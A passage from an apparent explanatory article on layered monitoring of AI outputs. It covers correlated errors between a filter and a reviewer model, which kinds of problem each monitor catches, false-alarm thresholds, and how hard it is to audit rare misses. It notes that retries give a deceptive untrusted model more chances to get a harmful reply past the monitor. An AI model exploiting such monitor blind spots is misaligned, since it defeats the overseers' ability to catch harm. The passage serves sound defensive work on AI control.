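| After a reviewer with the measured error rates | 49 | 2,600 | 2% |

In both cases, the reviewer reads only 5% of the outputs. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's. If both models misjudge answers about obscure medicines, for example, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

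Two different kinds of monitor can each catch problems that the other misses. In Dubey's tests, the Gemini reviewer caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted information, while the cheap monitor caught every case with corrupted information. To benefit from this, a company would have to send the reviewer some outputs that the cheap monitor had not flagged, because a reviewer that sees only flagged outputs can't catch what the cheap monitor misses.

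The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system requests another reply from the untrusted model, a false alarm delays the output by a few seconds, although repeated attempts give a deceptive model more chances to produce a harmful reply that passes. False alarms are much more disruptive if they stop an agent halfway through a task or require a person to step in. A company could use a low threshold for automatic review and a higher one for interruptions.

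Checking unflagged outputs at random would reveal a filter that often misses harm, but rare misses would be hard to find. In the example, the filter lets through 10 harmful outputs among about 950,000. Reviewers would have to read about 246,000 of the outputs it lets through to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The company could instead plant harmful outputs and count how many the filter catches, but this would measure its performance only on the kinds of harm that someone had thought to plant.
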